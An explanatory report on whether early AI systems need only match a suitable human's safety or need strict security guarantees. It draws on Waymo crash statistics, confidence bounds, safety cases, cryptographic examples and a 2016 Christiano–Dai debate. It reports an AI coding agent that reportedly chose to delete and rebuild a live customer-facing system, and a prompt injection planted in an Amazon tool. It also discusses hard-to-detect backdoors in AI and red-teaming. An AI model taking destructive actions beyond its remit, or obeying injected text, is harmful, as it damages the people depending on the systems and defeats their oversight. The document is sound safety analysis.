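# Whether early AI systems need only be as safe as people, or need strict security guarantees

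## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers in AI safety disagree about how safe the first general-purpose AI systems have to be. Some think an AI doing a person's job need only be as safe as a suitable person in that job, since companies and governments already rely on fallible people and badly secured computers. Others think an AI has to withstand intelligent attack from the start. The disagreement was theoretical for years because nobody had built such systems. It became practical when companies began giving real access to their computer systems to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer, choosing each step themselves.

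Suppose a company gives such an agent the same access as a junior engineer, so it can read the logs, edit the code and change the servers that customers depend on. Does the agent only have to be as trustworthy as the engineer, or must it resist anyone who tries to turn it against the company?

Something close to this reportedly happened in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud division. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a live system, and that the tool chose to delete the environment and rebuild it, which interrupted the service for 13 hours. By the same account, AWS treated the tool as an extension of the engineer who ran it, with the engineer's permissions, and no second person had to approve the change. Amazon disputes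 the story. In a statement quoted at length in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, the company blamed a misconfigured role and said that any developer tool, or an engineer working by hand, could have run into the same problem.

Amazon's defence is that the agent did what a careless engineer with too much access could have done. As a remedy, AWS made peer review compulsory for access to production (the live systems), the same check that software companies use on their human engineers.

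### Safety and security

Nobody attacked Kiro. The outage was a failure of safety, which means freedom from serious harm, whatever its cause. Security is narrower and usually harder to achieve. A secure system withstands an intelligent adversary that searches for failures to exploit. The adversary may be a hacker, a state or an AI with its own aims. In 2025, TechTarget reports, someone planted a malicious prompt injection in another Amazon tool, the Amazon Q extension for a code editor. Prompt injection means planting text that an AI will read and obey as though its user had written it. AWS attributed the incident to a badly scoped access token.

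Accidents and attacks call for different measurements. Suppose an agent handles 50 support tickets a day and makes a destructive mistake on one ticket in 10,000. If the tickets arrive more or less at random, the company can expect such a mistake about once every 200 days and can compare that rate with its engineers' record. This rate measures average-case performance, which is how a system does on the inputs that ordinary use brings. But if an outsider works out what in the bad ticket triggers the mistake, they can send that ticket repeatedly, and the one-in-10,000 rate is almost no help in predicting what will happen. The company then needs to know the agent's worst-case performance, which is how it does on the most damaging input an attacker can find.

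The two can differ greatly. Programs that beat the best players of the board game Go in normal play had a blind spot, and mid-level players who knew about it could win. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that adversarial attacks worked against every machine learning system of the time, even the most advanced, and that safety researchers had often assumed this weakness would go away on its own.

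*AI safety mindset*, an essay on Arbital, a website about the theory of AI alignment, explains the difference by comparing a bridge builder, who needs a design that stands, with a cryptographer, who needs a design that defeats every attack opponents can think of. A long run of failed attacks is evidence that the next one will fail, but not proof. This is why people want a security guarantee, which is a proof, or evidence close to a proof, that no attack within a stated class will succeed.

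The human-level standard requires that an AI cause no more harm than a suitable person would in the same role. It covers attacks, because people get attacked too. As Arbital points out, the best way to obtain a password is often to phone someone and pretend to be the IT department. An agent that meets the standard has to be about as hard to fool as the engineer whose access it has, but it does not need a security guarantee, because engineers do not have one either.

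### Three stages and an uneven middle

This report divides the development of AI into three stages. In the sub-human stage AI does worse than people at most work, in the human-level stage it does about as well, and in the superhuman stage it does clearly better. Early AI systems, the subject of the dispute, are the general-purpose systems of the first two stages. The human-level standard has no basis in the superhuman stage, since no person could fill the AI's role. *The Problem*, a later statement of the strict side's case, holds that AI is not limited to human ability and that superhuman AI with the wrong goals would be lethal.

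A good part of the disagreement is about how long the human-level stage will last. In *Success without dignity*, Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker and writer on AI risk, cites an analysis implying that "mere months" could separate roughly human-level AI from far more capable AI. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that he expects the first automated AI researchers to be expensive and inefficient. He thinks it would take years to get from them to an intelligence explosion, in which AI dramatically speeds up its own development.

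"Human level" is also imprecise because AI ability does not lie on a single scale. The forum essay *How dangerous is human-level AI?* assumes for simplicity an AI that understands the world and makes plans about as well as a person, but acknowledges that real systems will probably be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A commenter adds that human ability varies enormously, even within the top one per cent.

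*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that runs on Kiro and investigates alarms for the team behind Kiro's own chat service. At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm went off because responses from one AI model were stalling. Within thirteen and a half minutes, the agent had narrowed the cause to a software bug or a change in capacity, established that the fault was affecting customers, and recommended a next step in writing. Few engineers could do that just after waking up. The decision still stayed with the engineer on call, who typed one sentence. The agent only read data in 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team can require a check before the others run.

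This is a developer's account of one good night with his own company's product, so it is weak evidence. The evidence on coding is less favorable. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers, published in January 2026 by SonarSource, in which 96% did not trust AI-written code to be functionally correct. Just 48% said they always check such code before committing it. SonarSource sells a tool for checking code, so it has an interest in the result. Neither the triage figures nor the survey strictly tests ability; the survey measures trust, and the gate may reflect ordinary caution more than any known weakness. Still, it would be hard to assign a single human level to a system that reads logs faster than any colleague but writes code that nearly every colleague doubts. This report therefore treats the human-level stage as a range, and a system at that stage can have some abilities well above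 the range and others still below it.

Uneven ability makes AI systems awkward to compare with people, because employers expect certain skills to come together. An engineer who can rebuild an environment from scratch usually also knows not to try it on a live system during the working day, but an AI agent may have the first skill without the second. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) raises a similar worry about whole societies, which have long experience with human failings but little with systems that have a different mix of skills, work faster and are more deeply integrated into everything else.

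An AI as capable as a person would not necessarily be as dangerous. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* examines why no individual has taken over the world and which of those reasons would also hold back an AI. For instance, deleting an AI's files is easier than killing a person, but becomes much harder once the AI can copy itself. It concludes that a human-level AI could be less or more dangerous than an individual person, depending heavily on circumstances.

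### Where the dispute arose

The strict side took its central idea from computer security. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier describes the security mindset as thinking about how to make things fail, whereas good engineering involves thinking about how to make them work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, applied this mindset to AI by presuming a design broken until it had survived determined attempts to break it. They were concerned less with hackers than with the AI itself, because they expected that a sufficiently capable AI, searching hard for ways to reach its goal, would find the gaps in what its designers had specified, much as an attacker finds gaps in code. Much of the argument then took place on internet forums. Paul Christiano and Wei Dai debated in 2016 whether controlling an AI really requires robustness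 to hostile inputs, and in 2019 Ben Pace's *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* drew a reply from Shah, who thought it better to avoid creating powerful adversaries at all.

### The argument and three answers to it

The case for the human-level standard is scattered over a number of writers. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Early AI systems will mostly do work that people do now, with about the ability and the access of those people.
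2. Those people make mistakes, some of them are dishonest, and outsiders can trick them. The computers they work on are insecure as well.
3. Societies keep the resulting harm tolerable by ordinary means, such as limited access, review by colleagues, audits, the courts and repair after the event.
4. An AI that causes no more harm than a suitable person in the same role leaves the harm at a level that those means can already handle.
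5. AI will improve gradually enough for developers to notice new kinds of failure and correct them before systems clearly exceed people.

Therefore early AI systems need only meet the human-level standard, and strict security guarantees can wait.

The fallible people and insecure computers are the argument's baseline, the existing level of risk against which one judges a new system. The argument is about marginal risk, the risk that the system adds to what would exist without it. It also depends on the claim about gradual improvement. Without that claim, someone could be right that this year's agents are no worse than engineers and still be unprepared for next year's.

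Those who accept the argument hold that human-level safety suffices for now. Karnofsky comes near this view. He finds it plausible that fairly basic measures, such as training some AIs to look for dangers in others, will make roughly human-level systems safe, though he says his picture "won't have security mindset, to say the least". He claims only that fallible measures could be enough with some luck, and adds that this is no reason to relax. Shah relies more on gradual progress. He told Wiblin that AI development has been fairly smooth, which makes an unexpected leap in ability unlikely, but also that a model's tendency to misbehave can change considerably between versions, because small changes in training can have large effects. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a similar approach in 2025 for an early system with the ability of a human expert in at least some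 important fields. It would build many largely independent lines of defence and use them to catch early signs of misalignment, meaning an AI's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. The company believed this could remove almost all of the risk of unknowingly putting such a system where it could do severe harm, a claim about likelihood that falls far short of proof.

The MIRI writers want security from the start, but not through stronger containment. Arbital calls security against a superintelligence unobtainable, and makes the first line of defence an AI that does not want to do harm. It still applies computer security's attitude to small and exotic failures. In its example, NASA would not accept space probe software that crashes when the planets line up, however rarely that happens, because software that can crash at all has something wrong with its design. By that reasoning, an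 agent that deletes a live environment in some odd situation is badly designed, even though engineers sometimes do the same. One can also argue for this position from the threat of outside attackers, or from correlated failure, in which many copies of a system fail together because they share a flaw.

The remaining position is that the standard should rise with ability. A commenter on the Arbital essay, who described his disagreements with MIRI as fairly mild, held a related view early on. He was inclined to stay "relatively unconservative" for the time being and move towards the security mindset once researchers had some idea which approaches to controlling AI could work at all. He guessed that the same order would have suited the early days of cryptography. He tied the stricter standard to researchers' understanding, but *How dangerous is human-level AI?* gives a reason to tie it to ability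 instead. It suggests that the risk climbs quite steeply as ability grows, perhaps already within the range of very capable people, since good security engineers do not find it terribly hard to discover security holes. Anyone who holds this position has to say which ability should trigger the stricter standard and how to measure it, because an agent may be better than most engineers at finding holes in other people's software but still judge poorly when to leave a live system alone.

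## What "as safe as a human" can mean

Applying the human-level standard requires deciding what to count harm against and which person to compare the AI with. An agent's result can depend on these choices, so people who accept the standard may still disagree about whether a particular agent meets it.

### Harm per decision, per role and in total

Harm per decision is the average harm that follows from one action, such as one change to a live system. Harm per role is the harm that comes from one post over a year, however many actions the holder of the post takes. Total harm covers everything that all copies of the AI do:

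total harm = number of decisions × failure rate × harm per failure

Suppose an engineer makes 1,000 changes a year to live systems, one change in 1,000 causes an outage, and an outage costs $10,000. An AI agent takes over the job. Each of its changes is half as likely to cause an outage, and its outages are no worse, but it makes 100,000 changes a year because it works fast and around the clock.

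| Who makes the changes | Changes a year | Outages a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 1,000 | 1 | $10,000 |
| The AI agent | 100,000 | 50 | $500,000 |
| 100 engineers | 100,000 | 100 | $1,000,000 |

The agent is half as likely as the engineer to fail on any one change, but it makes a hundred times as many changes, so it does fifty times as much harm in the same role. To keep the total harm at the engineer's level, it would have to fail only once in 100,000 changes.

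Whether the fiftyfold increase is bad depends on what the company would have done without the agent. If it would have hired 100 engineers to make the same changes, they would have caused 100 outages a year, and the agent has halved that number. If it would have made do with one engineer, 49 of the 50 outages are new. The agent's failure rate is the same in both cases, and no test of the agent can show which case applies.

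The argument for the human-level standard seems to work only if "as safe as a human" refers to total harm. Its fourth step is that if an AI does no more harm than a person, reviews, audits and courts can already handle that harm. But a team that can properly investigate one outage a year may not keep up with 50, even if each change is safer than before. Supporters could answer that AI will speed up the investigations too. That is plausible, but the argument then depends on how well AI investigates, as well as on institutions that have long dealt with people.

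Something like this has already happened with driverless cars. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counted the crashes of these cars that were serious enough to report to the police. The number rose from 16 in 2023 to 47 in 2024, even though the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles, because the cars drove more than four times as many miles.

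*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) recommends estimating exposure, the opportunity for harm to occur, separately from the harm per unit of exposure. If exposure grows while harm per unit falls, the paper calls the trend "mitigating" and advises continued monitoring. A system whose failure rate halved while its use grew a hundredfold would get that label, though its total harm would have risen fiftyfold. The label is appropriate if the system is replacing riskier human work, but misleading if the work is new.

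For most AI systems, nobody outside the company knows how many people use them or how many decisions they make. Mengesha and colleagues show how little can be learned from a count of incidents without those figures. They searched a public database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. But the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nine of the twelve entries were individual cases or safety tests, so nearly all of the increase must come from the other three, which were composite reports about many users.

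Whether a safer AI reduces total harm also depends on how much of its work replaces human work. Teoh and colleagues warn that robotaxis could reduce or even reverse their benefit to the population if they add traffic. Waymo replies on its safety page that crashes would rise only if it increased overall mileage by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. But the outcome depends on the share of Waymo's miles that replace human miles, not on overall mileage. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so each of its miles carries about 18% of the human risk. Injury crashes therefore rise if fewer than about 18 in every 100 Waymo miles replace a human mile. A taxi service probably exceeds that threshold easily, since most of its passengers would otherwise have taken another car. An agent that makes software cheap might not, because companies may respond by ordering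 more software.

### Which person?

The average person is the easiest benchmark to use, because the statistics describe the average. On the road, that average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Suppose that impaired drivers drive one mile in 50 and crash 15 times as often per mile as sober ones. The average crash rate is then 28% above the sober rate, so a car that matched the average would be more dangerous than a sober driver. If such cars replaced human drivers at random, the number of crashes would stay the same, but some of the risk would move from passengers of reckless drivers to passengers of careful ones.

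One can compare a driverless car with how people actually drive or with how well a person could drive. Teoh and colleagues regard both comparisons as legitimate. They used average actual driving, partly because the data exist, and warned that beating that average does not make a deployment safe.

Waymo evaluates how its cars avoid collisions against a more demanding benchmark, a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict ahead. The company says it cannot turn this model into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that condition. It also says there are no public data good enough to use taxi drivers, the obvious professional benchmark. Waymo does have one comparison with a better-performing group, the newest human-driven vehicles. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury than that group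 and 92% fewer than human-driven vehicles in general. The choice of benchmark made little difference there because the gap was so large, but it would make a great deal of difference for a system close to human level.

The natural comparison for an agent with access to a company's servers is the employee who would otherwise have that access. Employers interview such people, check their references, start them on work where mistakes do little harm, and dismiss some of those who turn out to be careless or dishonest. Because of this selection, staff in sensitive posts presumably do less harm than the general population would in their place. "Suitable person" in the human-level standard therefore has to mean someone who has passed this kind of selection. Otherwise, the standard would allow a company to give an agent access that it would never give to a stranger.

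It is less clear how an employer could select an AI in the same way. Five years of careful work are good evidence of how an engineer will work in the sixth, but a track record is much weaker evidence for a model that its developer replaces every few months. Figures for how often vetted engineers bring down live systems are also far harder to find than figures for car crashes, so in practice the comparison tends to rest on managers' impressions.

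### The reasonable person

Courts decide whether someone was negligent by asking what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances, a benchmark that does not depend on statistics. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) proposes making this standard an explicit goal of AI research, so that a model would have to behave at least as well as a reasonable person in the same domain.

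The reasonable person standard can demand more care than the average person takes. In Rane's example, the average person may occasionally text while driving, but the reasonable person would not. The standard is also objective, so it makes no allowance for someone who is habitually careless. Rane cites *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, in which a man built a haystack on the edge of his land despite his neighbour's repeated warnings about fire. The stack caught fire and burned down the neighbour's property. The man pleaded that he had not been intelligent enough to see the danger, but the court made him pay. Rane argues that, similarly, an AI model's known erratic behaviour does not excuse the harm it causes, and makes some harm foreseeable to whoever deploys it.

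She also wants developers to look at the type of mistake as well as the number, and to ask whether a person could understand the mistake, work around it and limit the damage. Crash rates are little help in judging this. In 2023 a driverless car made by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A driver who knew that someone was under the car would have stayed put, even if Cruise's cars had crashed far less often than human drivers. Similarly, one can ask of the AWS outage whether a reasonable engineer would have deleted and rebuilt a system that customers were using. Asking this doesn't require knowing how often engineers do so.

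The proposal's main advantage is that it can be used to judge a single incident. Its weakness is that it does not limit the total number of mistakes. An agent that made only reasonable mistakes would pass even if it made them a hundred times as often as an engineer.

Rane admits that the reasonableness standard has several limits. She would not apply it to AI systems that are valuable because they find solutions people would not, such as those that play Go or predict protein structures, as long as they stay within their narrow uses. What counts as reasonable also varies by place and changes over time. An AI built in the United States to spot poachers in African national parks might not recognise a farmer protecting his livestock at the edge of the reserve. A century or two ago, people would have thought it unreasonable for women to be lawyers. In court, each side can challenge the other's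 account of what was reasonable, and doing the same with AI would require systems that ordinary people can question and understand. Intent also matters in criminal law, and it is unclear what intent would mean for a model. Rane does not think anyone can reduce reasonableness to numbers in advance. In policing, where the stakes are very high, she treats the standard as a minimum and would ideally add more restrictions.

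Another difficulty is that AI systems can surpass people in some abilities, so a standard built around human limits excuses failures that an AI could have avoided. Courts judge a police officer's use of force from the position of a reasonable officer on the scene, with that officer's limited view and time to think. A driverless car has sensors on all sides. If it detects a child whom a careful driver would have missed, and hits the child anyway, it has done much worse than it should have, even though a reasonable person would have done no better.

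*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* also relies on the idea of reasonableness, but for a narrower purpose. It proposes that AI systems follow detailed specifications and, where these are unclear, do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. The jurors' role is to judge conduct, and a juror who sometimes texts while driving can still recognise that it is wrong. The essay calls for the systems themselves to be much more reliable than people. In high-stakes uses, it says, developers should be able to ensure compliance to as many "nines" of reliability as the application requires, even when adversaries supply part of the input. It adds that nobody knows how to do this yet.

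### The evidence from driverless cars

Driving is probably the job in which the comparison between AI and people has gone furthest. The mile is a convenient unit, and police have recorded human drivers' failures for decades, but the comparison still takes a lot of work.

Waymo builds its human benchmark from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the company raises the human injury rate to compensate. It also gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, since dense areas tend to have more crashes.

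The most recent peer-reviewed comparison on Waymo's list is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the company's own research by Kusano and colleagues. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes with a reported injury also fell significantly.

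Waymo has since extended the count to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. By its figures, about three crashes seriously injured or killed someone, compared with the roughly 58 expected of average human drivers over the same distance. The smallest reduction in injury crashes was for rear-end collisions, at 48%. The company publishes the underlying data so that others can check its figures, but it is measuring its own product.

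Teoh and colleagues work outside the company, at IIHS, which The Drive notes is backed by the insurance industry. They submitted their study to a journal in July 2026, but it has not yet passed peer review. They started with the 1,692 reports that operators of driverless cars filed with the federal government between July 2021 and the end of 2024, and removed duplicates to get 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, involved a person driving, or were not really crashes, such as a car running over small debris, which left 736.

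Most of these crashes were trivial, because the rules made companies report contact that an ordinary driver would ignore. The researchers read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes (22%), 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no driver. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its mileage.

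Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. That is a reduction of 68%, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Human crash rates differ between cities, but weighting them by Waymo's mileage in each city still gives a reduction of about 67%. Waymo's results also vary widely by city, with 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but it was based on only two crashes.

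The results also vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars very rarely ran into the vehicle in front, with a ratio of 0.09. For crashes involving cyclists, the ratio was 1.19, but the study had only three such crashes and the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars might be much safer for cyclists than human drivers or much more dangerous. Waymo's later and larger count has nine crashes that injured cyclists against a benchmark of 65, which suggests that the cars are safer.

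Some of the difference may come from where and how the cars operate. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes (though the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of those). About half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Judging which crashes a reasonable person would report is also subjective, though the researchers tried to be conservative by counting every "maybe" as a yes.

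The human benchmark can vary widely even for one city. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS estimate that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71. The correction for unreported injuries explains only part of the gap. Much of the rest is probably geography, since IIHS averages over the whole urban area and Waymo weights its figure towards the districts its cars serve. Both find that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, with reductions of 76% and 90%. But a car with three injury crashes per million miles would be more dangerous than a human driver by the IIHS benchmark and safer by Waymo's.

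With those reservations, the evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers is strong. Studies using police records, insurance claims and researchers' own reading of the reports all support this. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types across every company that files reports. This method doesn't use mileage, so it cannot produce a crash rate, but its results are consistent with those of the other studies.

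A good average safety record has not always been enough to keep self-driving cars on the road. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Teoh and colleagues write that this and the Cruise accident were enough to "reduce public confidence and shut down L4 programs". (L4, or Level 4, cars drive themselves without supervision under set conditions.) Cruise had published no mileage that would have let outsiders compare its cars with human drivers. The public may have been wrong about the average risk in both cases. People seem to react to the kind of failure as well as the rate, much as Rane thinks they should.

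Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before releasing each version, using a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence. It does not treat a lower crash rate as proof. The company also cites modelling by the research organisation RAND, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This finding is a good reason to accept a modest standard where people are already dying and the new system would replace the cause, but a weaker one where an AI would do work that nobody does now.

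### How long a clean record has to be

Waymo has driven enough miles to compare injuries but says it has not yet driven enough to compare deaths. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three shows why.

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, one looks for the value of *p* at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

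(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure, is about 3/*n*.

An agent that handles 50 support tickets a day would need to handle 30,000 tickets, which takes 600 days, without a destructive mistake before its owner could say with 95% confidence that it makes such mistakes on fewer than one ticket in 10,000. The record has to be long enough that a system failing at the benchmark rate would be expected to fail about three times.

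By June 2026, Waymo had driven 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles without a crash that caused serious or fatal injuries. A typical driver would have had about ten such crashes over that distance, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. At an earlier count, Waymo had also driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without such a crash. A typical driver would have had about 1.2, and would have had none about 30% of the time, so the Atlanta record is weaker evidence of safety.

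Deaths are rarer, at around 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles driven in America since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND paper, that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The rule of three gives the same figure for a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

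Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. At the human rate in their data, people driving that distance would be expected to have only about 1.1 fatal crashes, and would have none about a third of the time. Waymo's total is now almost 275 million miles, but the company does not report fatal crashes separately, so the mileage alone doesn't show whether its cars have them less often than human drivers do.

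A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would almost always fail the test, because it would have a 95% chance of at least one death within 275 million miles. Passing can show that a system is clearly safer than people, but showing that its failure rate is close to the human rate means waiting for many failures by both the system and people, and agreeing in advance how close is close enough.

The same system must also drive all the miles. In most of its research, Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, because dividing them would leave too few for each. Its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so a single version would need well over a year to reach 275 million. Combining versions is reasonable if each is at least as safe as the last. That assumption is riskier for AI agents because, as Shah observes, small changes in training can have large effects on how a model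 behaves.

Suppose people in some role cause a catastrophe once in every 100,000 working years. By the rule of three, an AI would need to work 300,000 years without one to demonstrate parity. A company running 1,000 copies would have to wait 300 years. It could instead run 300,000 copies for a year, but the rule assumes independent trials, and copies of one model may share a flaw. Collecting the record could also do harm, because an AI only as safe as people would cause about three catastrophes on average in that time. If no person has ever caused a catastrophe of the kind in question, the human rate is also unknown, and counting cannot establish what rate the AI would have to match.

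Developers have to rely on argument instead, which is one reason for the interest in safety cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines seven components of an argument that an AI system cannot help with serious cyberattacks. If the components are independent and all have to hold, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ is about 0.95). With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion falls to about 70%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach 99.3% where the evidence involves judgements about the future. They leave open whether any practical method could give enough confidence when the possible harm is catastrophic, though several different arguments for the same claim might help.

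Even 95% confidence in a safety case is low when the potential harm is a catastrophe. If a safety case gives a one-in-a-million chance of disaster but has a 5% chance of being wrong, nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that it is wrong.

### Where the precedent stops

Driverless cars support a limited version of the human-level standard. An AI can do better than people at a dangerous job, and outsiders can verify this if the company publishes how much work the AI has done. But this depends on features of driving that most general-purpose AI work lacks.

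Waymo's cars operate only in certain areas and conditions and can contact human staff in unusual situations, so their safety record is that of a system that includes people. General-purpose AI has no such natural boundary, and no unit like the mile for measuring its use. As *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* points out, it can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can be used, so nobody can track its safety through a single outcome, as airlines can by counting safe landings.

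The harm from one crash is also bounded. A car can kill several people but not a million, so an average over many miles gives a fair idea of the risk. An AI agent might instead cause $1,000 of damage on one task in 10,000, and $10 billion of damage on one task in ten million. After a million tasks, its owner will have seen about a hundred small failures and, with a probability of about 90%, no large one. An owner who has seen no large failure will estimate the harm at ten cents per task, but the true average is about $1,000, nearly all of it from the large failures.

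Finally, cars seldom face an adversary. Other people on the road may be careless or drunk, but very few are trying to make a Waymo crash. Waymo's 271 million miles therefore measure average-case performance. An agent that reads web pages, emails and code from strangers is exposed to prompt injection, so a similar record would be a poor guide to its safety.

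## What a strict security guarantee would be

The people who want strict guarantees for AI took their standard from computer security, which has dealt for decades with attackers who choose the inputs.

### One design against every attack

A good cipher is harder to find and to verify than a good bridge design, because a cipher has to defeat every attack and a bridge only has to stand. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will carry its loads, but a cryptographer has no complete list of attacks to check against. Arbital counts only the attacks that the opponents can think of, so the difficulty depends on who the opponents are.

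Designers also tend to be poor judges of their own work. Philip Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, devised a cipher at college in the early 1970s and believed that no intelligence agency could break it. Years later he found the same cipher in introductory textbooks, as an easy homework exercise in code-breaking. This is why people with a security mindset presume a new design is broken until others have tried hard to break it and failed. Making the design more complicated often doesn't help. In 1926 the makers of the German Enigma machine added a part that sent each letter back through the wheels for a second round of scrambling. As a side effect, the machine could never encode a letter as itself, which greatly helped codebreakers.

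The same mindset treats a "harmless" failure as a bug. Companies that didn't want replies to their emails used to put an invented return address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not control, presumably thinking that replies would vanish. Then someone registered the domain and began to receive the replies, as well as bounced messages that contained bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat every crash as a security flaw, however exotic its cause. An attacker may be able to combine several harmless failures into a harmful one. A crash also shows that the developers were wrong about what their code can do, so they may be wrong about its security too.

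This takes a lot of work, and Arbital concedes that it would be a poor use of limited resources for a word processor that nobody relies on for anything critical. It is also where the two standards differ most in daily practice. The human-level standard measures harm, so occasionally opening a file it had no reason to open doesn't count against an agent. Someone with the security mindset would want to know why the agent opened the file before giving it more access.

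Even a mathematical proof of security may not cover every attack. Arbital describes a program that demands a password before it carries out some dangerous action. The builder proves that the program never acts without the password and only ever replies "Yep" or "Nope", then locks the machine in a fortress with a single cable to the outside. An attacker can still get the password by timing the replies. The program compares a guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right. The attacker tries each possible first letter many times, keeps the slowest, then moves to the second letter. A password of 20 lower-case letters has about 2 × 10²⁸ possible values, but the attacker compares only 26 letters at each of 20 positions, or 520 candidates. Researchers demonstrated a more complicated timing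 attack on real web servers in 2003.

The builder's proof was correct, but it covered only the content of the replies, and the attacker used their timing. A security guarantee always applies to a stated class of attacks, and whoever defines the class can leave some out.

### The exchange between Christiano and Dai

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, claimed that the problems of controlling AI and securing it are basically the same. His main reason was that adversaries will construct situations in which an AI fails. A small difference between an AI's values and its operators' values might never matter in ordinary use, but anyone who can profit from the difference will look for an input that exposes it. He therefore expected control problems to appear first as security problems, and thought researchers should usually describe them that way because it sounds less exotic.

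Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, hoped the analogy would not extend that far. If it did, nobody could control an AI without making it robust to hostile inputs, and he knew of only two ways to make a computer system robust: proving that it is secure, or finding its flaws before an attacker does and fixing them.

Christiano replied that the requirement should depend on the adversary. He would be content with an AI that was safe against adversaries no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power. He thought it unreasonable to ask for more, because a sufficiently powerful adversary can always find a way in, even if it has to break into the building. He considered ordinary security flaws a problem because an attacker doesn't need to be much smarter than the defender to exploit them.

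Dai agreed that this sounded more realistic but could not see how it made the task easier. Proving a system secure against such adversaries would require stating "no smarter than the best AI" as a mathematical condition. Cryptographers have something like this for the RSA cipher, which relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of very large numbers, but no such condition exists for intelligence. To find the flaws first, the developers would have to find every flaw that the adversary could find, which is hopeless if the adversary is even slightly smarter than they are.

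Christiano thought the only serious candidate for a strict guarantee was adversarial training, in which a red team (people or AIs whose job is to attack the system) looks for inputs that cause a catastrophe and the developers train the AI to handle them. Dai objected that a red team finds only the kinds of flaws it is good at finding, and that another AI with the same computing power but different abilities might find others. A person also has to teach the red team what counts as a catastrophe, and that person will fail to recognise some catastrophes.

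Another participant doubted that control problems would generally appear first as security problems. An AI might fail only when its input contains a certain password. Outsiders could not guess the password, so years of hostile use might not reveal the flaw, but the AI itself might be able to use it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites research on backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger, which a red team would be unlikely to find.

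Christiano accepted only part of MIRI's version of the analogy. In the comments on Arbital, he called it intuitive and fairly defensible to assume that a powerful optimiser will find any loophole in its instructions. He thought it much more speculative to assume that training an impressive AI may produce a malicious superintelligence, and complained that the essay did not defend that claim. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had selected only for reproduction, yet had produced people, who want many other things. Someone can accept the security mindset as a way of checking designs without accepting that early AI systems are likely to be adversaries.

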